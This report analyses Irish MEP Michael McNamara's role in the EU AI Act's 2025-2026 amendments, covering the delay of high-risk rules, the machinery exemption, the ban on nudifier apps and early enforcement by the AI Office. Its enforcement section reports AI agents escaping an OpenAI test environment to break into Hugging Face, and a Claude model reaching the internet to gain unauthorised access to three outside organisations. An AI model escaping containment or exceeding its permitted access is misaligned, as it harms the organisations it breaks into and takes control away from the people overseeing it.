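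By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not among them. The co-chairs had therefore won over most of the leading Western developers, although the AI Office made signing easier by giving companies time to put the measures in place. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office would not necessarily treat a company that fell short at first as breaking its commitments.

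### McNamara on delay and overregulation

On 27 February 2025, *EU’s AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation* (Mathew, 2025) reported McNamara as saying that the EU acknowledged a degree of overregulation and that the Commission generally wanted to simplify the AI Act. The source is a one-sentence digest, credited to the Indian newspaper The Economic Times, that paraphrases him without quoting him. It attributes these views to the EU and the Commission, so it is weak evidence that he thought the Act itself excessive.

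In a June article for The Irish Times, *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI, but Europe must act*, McNamara (2025) described a prevailing mood of "deregulation and simplification" that the Parliament had to work against. He wrote that citizens, artists and member states were asking the Parliament to fill gaps already appearing in the law, and that time to do so was running out. He wanted the EU to do more on copyright, his main concern, which he called "not a mere technical issue" but a matter of Europe's cultural sovereignty and democratic resilience.

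He was more flexible about timing. The Commission was considering pausing some duties for general-purpose models because the code was late. At the 2025 conference where he called the Act "very far from perfect", McNamara said a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work", as Duball reported. He did not say how long would be too long. His reasoning supports a delay while companies wait for guidance on how to comply, but offers much less support for postponing the rules because people dislike them.

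Several European industries called for a pause to the whole Act. In July the Commission ruled out moving the legal deadlines, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

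## Amending the AI Act and the start of enforcement, 2026

### Why the Commission reopened the Act

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became known as the AI Omnibus. An omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws at once. This one would postpone the Act's high-risk rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026, and permanently change some of its other rules.

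The main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies needed more time to finish the harmonised standards. These technical specifications turn the Act's general duties, such as checking data quality, into steps that a company can follow to show that its system complies. Many member states had also not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted, cites both problems.

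McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur on the bill in January 2026, alongside IMCO's Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party. McNamara accepted that the August deadline was unworkable but distrusted the Commission's method. In his first statement, Duball reported, he said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". That spring he wrote in *Legislating in the age of AI* that "simplification" was often just an attempt to erode protections, with "business concerns", meaning industry lobbying, replacing impact assessments. The Commission had not assessed the impact of this bill. He did not explain why the standards were missing, calling the reasons "a separate story in itself".

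A short delay while companies wait for standards probably needs little economic study. His objection applies more strongly to the bill's permanent changes, such as lighter duties on staff training and simpler registration of some systems.

### From the committees to the final vote

LIBE and IMCO approved an amended bill on 18 March 2026. The full Parliament adopted it as its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text behind closed doors in a trilogue. McNamara later described the talks as "both fast and fierce", with sessions in Strasbourg running late into the night. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for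 a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

On 16 June the Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

The bill received 146 fewer votes in favour than in March, but only 12 more MEPs voted against it, so most of the lost support turned into abstentions. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the right-wing Patriots for Europe group refused to back the compromise and that most French members of the Socialist group and of Renew, McNamara's own group, abstained.

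Changes to the product rules may explain some of this. In March, MEPs voted for lighter AI Act duties for many products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The final law exempted only machinery outright. MEPs who wanted less regulation therefore got less than they had voted for, and those who opposed any exemption could still object to the one for machinery.

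### The new dates

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. MEPs had asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan.

The Act's watermarking rule requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but the Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. The Parliament proposed 2 November 2026, according to RTÉ's *MEPs back proposed ban on 'nudification' apps*. The institutions compromised on 2 December 2026. Systems launched after 2 August got no extra time.

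### The machinery exemption

Some machines use AI for safety, for instance to stop a saw when a hand comes near the blade. Under the 2024 text, their manufacturers might have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The new law takes machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and leaves it to the Machinery Regulation.

To prevent a gap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. These acts have to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. McNamara called this a "limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards". Whether it lowers protection depends on what the Commission writes in the delegated acts, which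 the Parliament can veto.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws for other industries already give at least equivalent protection, and it can then limit the overlapping AI Act duties. The law also clarifies that an AI feature that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The ban on nudifiers

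In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. X reportedly removed the capability after regulators around the world objected. Duball reported that when McNamara announced his appointment as rapporteur, he said banning intimate deepfakes under the AI Act would "provide legal clarity".

The Commission's bill contained no such ban. When MEPs raised the idea, opponents argued that the AI Act was the wrong law for it and that the EU should deal with the problem elsewhere. McNamara replied, "As legislators, it is our job to legislate." He argued that the technology had moved faster than the law and that waiting for another process would leave women and girls exposed to abuse that was already happening.

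This answers the call to wait, but doesn't show that the AI Act was the right law. A better argument for using the Act is that it can stop companies supplying the tools, whereas criminal law mainly deals with the people who make or share the images.

Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* quotes McNamara saying he "made sure this issue was brought into" the law. The committees' amendments in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) support part of his claim. Amendment 5 adds a passage, absent from the Commission's text, on the "urgent need for explicit regulatory prohibition" of nudification apps. But the report lists both rapporteurs and does not show who proposed the amendment.

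The Council also sought a ban, as McNamara acknowledged. Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed the "Grok amendment" in talks between governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). McNamara deserves a good share of the credit because he raised the idea early and helped negotiate the final wording, but the law might well have included a ban without him, since governments were also pressing for one.

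A company may not offer an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and the company must respond when it learns that people are getting around them.

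Consent must be explicit and specific to the creation or alteration of the image. A company selling a tool intended for intimate images of real people must provide a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish images or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. A separate clause bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Consent is not a defence under that clause, but police work and safety testing can be exempt.

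Users, whom the Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a system to make this material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate at home is a matter for criminal law. The AI Act alone therefore cannot reach many of the people who make these images, and those who wanted to deal with the problem in other legislation were partly right.

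The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses.

Enforcement started unevenly. The week before, 81 MEPs had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Belgium expects its telecoms regulator to play the central role, but its parliament had not passed the necessary law or scheduled a vote on it, The Brussels Times reported. These gaps probably matter more for small nudifier apps than for Grok, because the 2026 law gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in very large online platforms. The Commission has also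 asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to curb the spread of these tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026), which summarises a Courthouse News report.

### "Legal certainty" or a "pause button"

The two rapporteurs described their law differently in the June debate. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. McNamara said the aim was "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". The Parliament's announcement of the vote quoted both statements.

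The amending law paused the high-risk rules, the heaviest duties in the Act short of a ban, but "pause button" overstates its effect. It did not suspend the existing bans or the duties of general-purpose model developers, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and most of the transparency rules started in August 2026 as planned.

This delay can reasonably be considered deregulation in itself. Until December 2027, job applicants rejected by CV-sorting software will lack the protection that the Act promised from August 2026. Some of the effect will last longer, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If one unit of a model is on the market before the deadline, the company can keep selling identical units. A company that launches hiring software in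 November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The 2024 Act already exempted existing systems, but the postponement lets another sixteen months of new products qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

McNamara defends the delay by arguing that companies "couldn't comply with rules when the technical standards hadn't even been written yet" (Irish Legal News, *Michael McNamara delivers on pledge to enact EU-wide AI ‘nudifier’ ban*). This is slightly overstated, since a company can show compliance without harmonised standards, but doing so is more expensive and less certain. Countries without a working authority wouldn't have been ready to enforce the rules either. These are good reasons for a delay, but they don't explain why products launched during it should escape the rules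 afterwards.

He also said the changes came "without removing the protections that make this legislation worth having". The Parliament did preserve some of them. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood the AI they used, and the Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments to encourage training. MEPs kept a duty on companies, but the final version only requires them to support staff's learning, not to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The Parliament also tightened a proposal to let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Companies can do so only where "strictly necessary".

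### Ireland's presidency and the wider digital omnibus

Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council in July 2026 and began chairing governments' negotiations on the remaining digital bills. The largest, the Digital Omnibus, would change EU law on data protection, cookies and the reporting of cybersecurity incidents.

In his article on the presidency that month, McNamara argued that some of these changes were genuine simplification but others needed "far more scrutiny than a fast-track process allows". Most of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and its Data Protection Commission supervises many of them. McNamara thought this gave the government useful knowledge of how regulation works in practice, but also obliged it not to serve "whichever Big Tech executive happened to visit Dublin most recently". He did not say which provisions Ireland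 should resist. The Council agreed its position on the bill on 21 October, and the next day the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba criticised proposals in it to make personal data easier to use for training AI.

McNamara thinks the EU can also update the AI Act without new legislation. The Commission can change some parts, such as the high-risk list, through delegated acts, and it can issue guidelines on how the rules apply. But it cannot change the list of banned practices by either means, so the nudifier ban needed an amendment passed by the Parliament and the Council.

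### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.

Two incidents that summer were the AI Office's first big test. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said on 9 October that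 the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce under Article 55 include those that arise from development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers everything before release, the AI Office could do little about a dangerous model until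 the developer put it on the market, even if the model had already broken into other organisations' systems. That reading would greatly weaken Article 55, but the exemption's wording gives the companies a serious defence.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

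McNamara does not appear to have commented publicly on the two cases or on the research exemption. His co-chair, Benifei, has used the debate to call for new liability rules, because the AI Act allows regulators to fine a company but does not provide compensation for its victims. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim damages.

McNamara spoke about international cooperation on AI risk in a plenary debate on 22 October. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," he said, naming China and adding that the EU also needed to talk to the United States. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) found broad support for such talks among MEPs, several of whom compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Lagodinsky called for a binding "AI restraint treaty" that would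 include China and the United States. Voss wanted international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems go on the market. Kokalari put more weight on competitiveness, arguing that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape the global rules. In his reported remarks, McNamara did not say what an agreement should contain or how countries would verify compliance.
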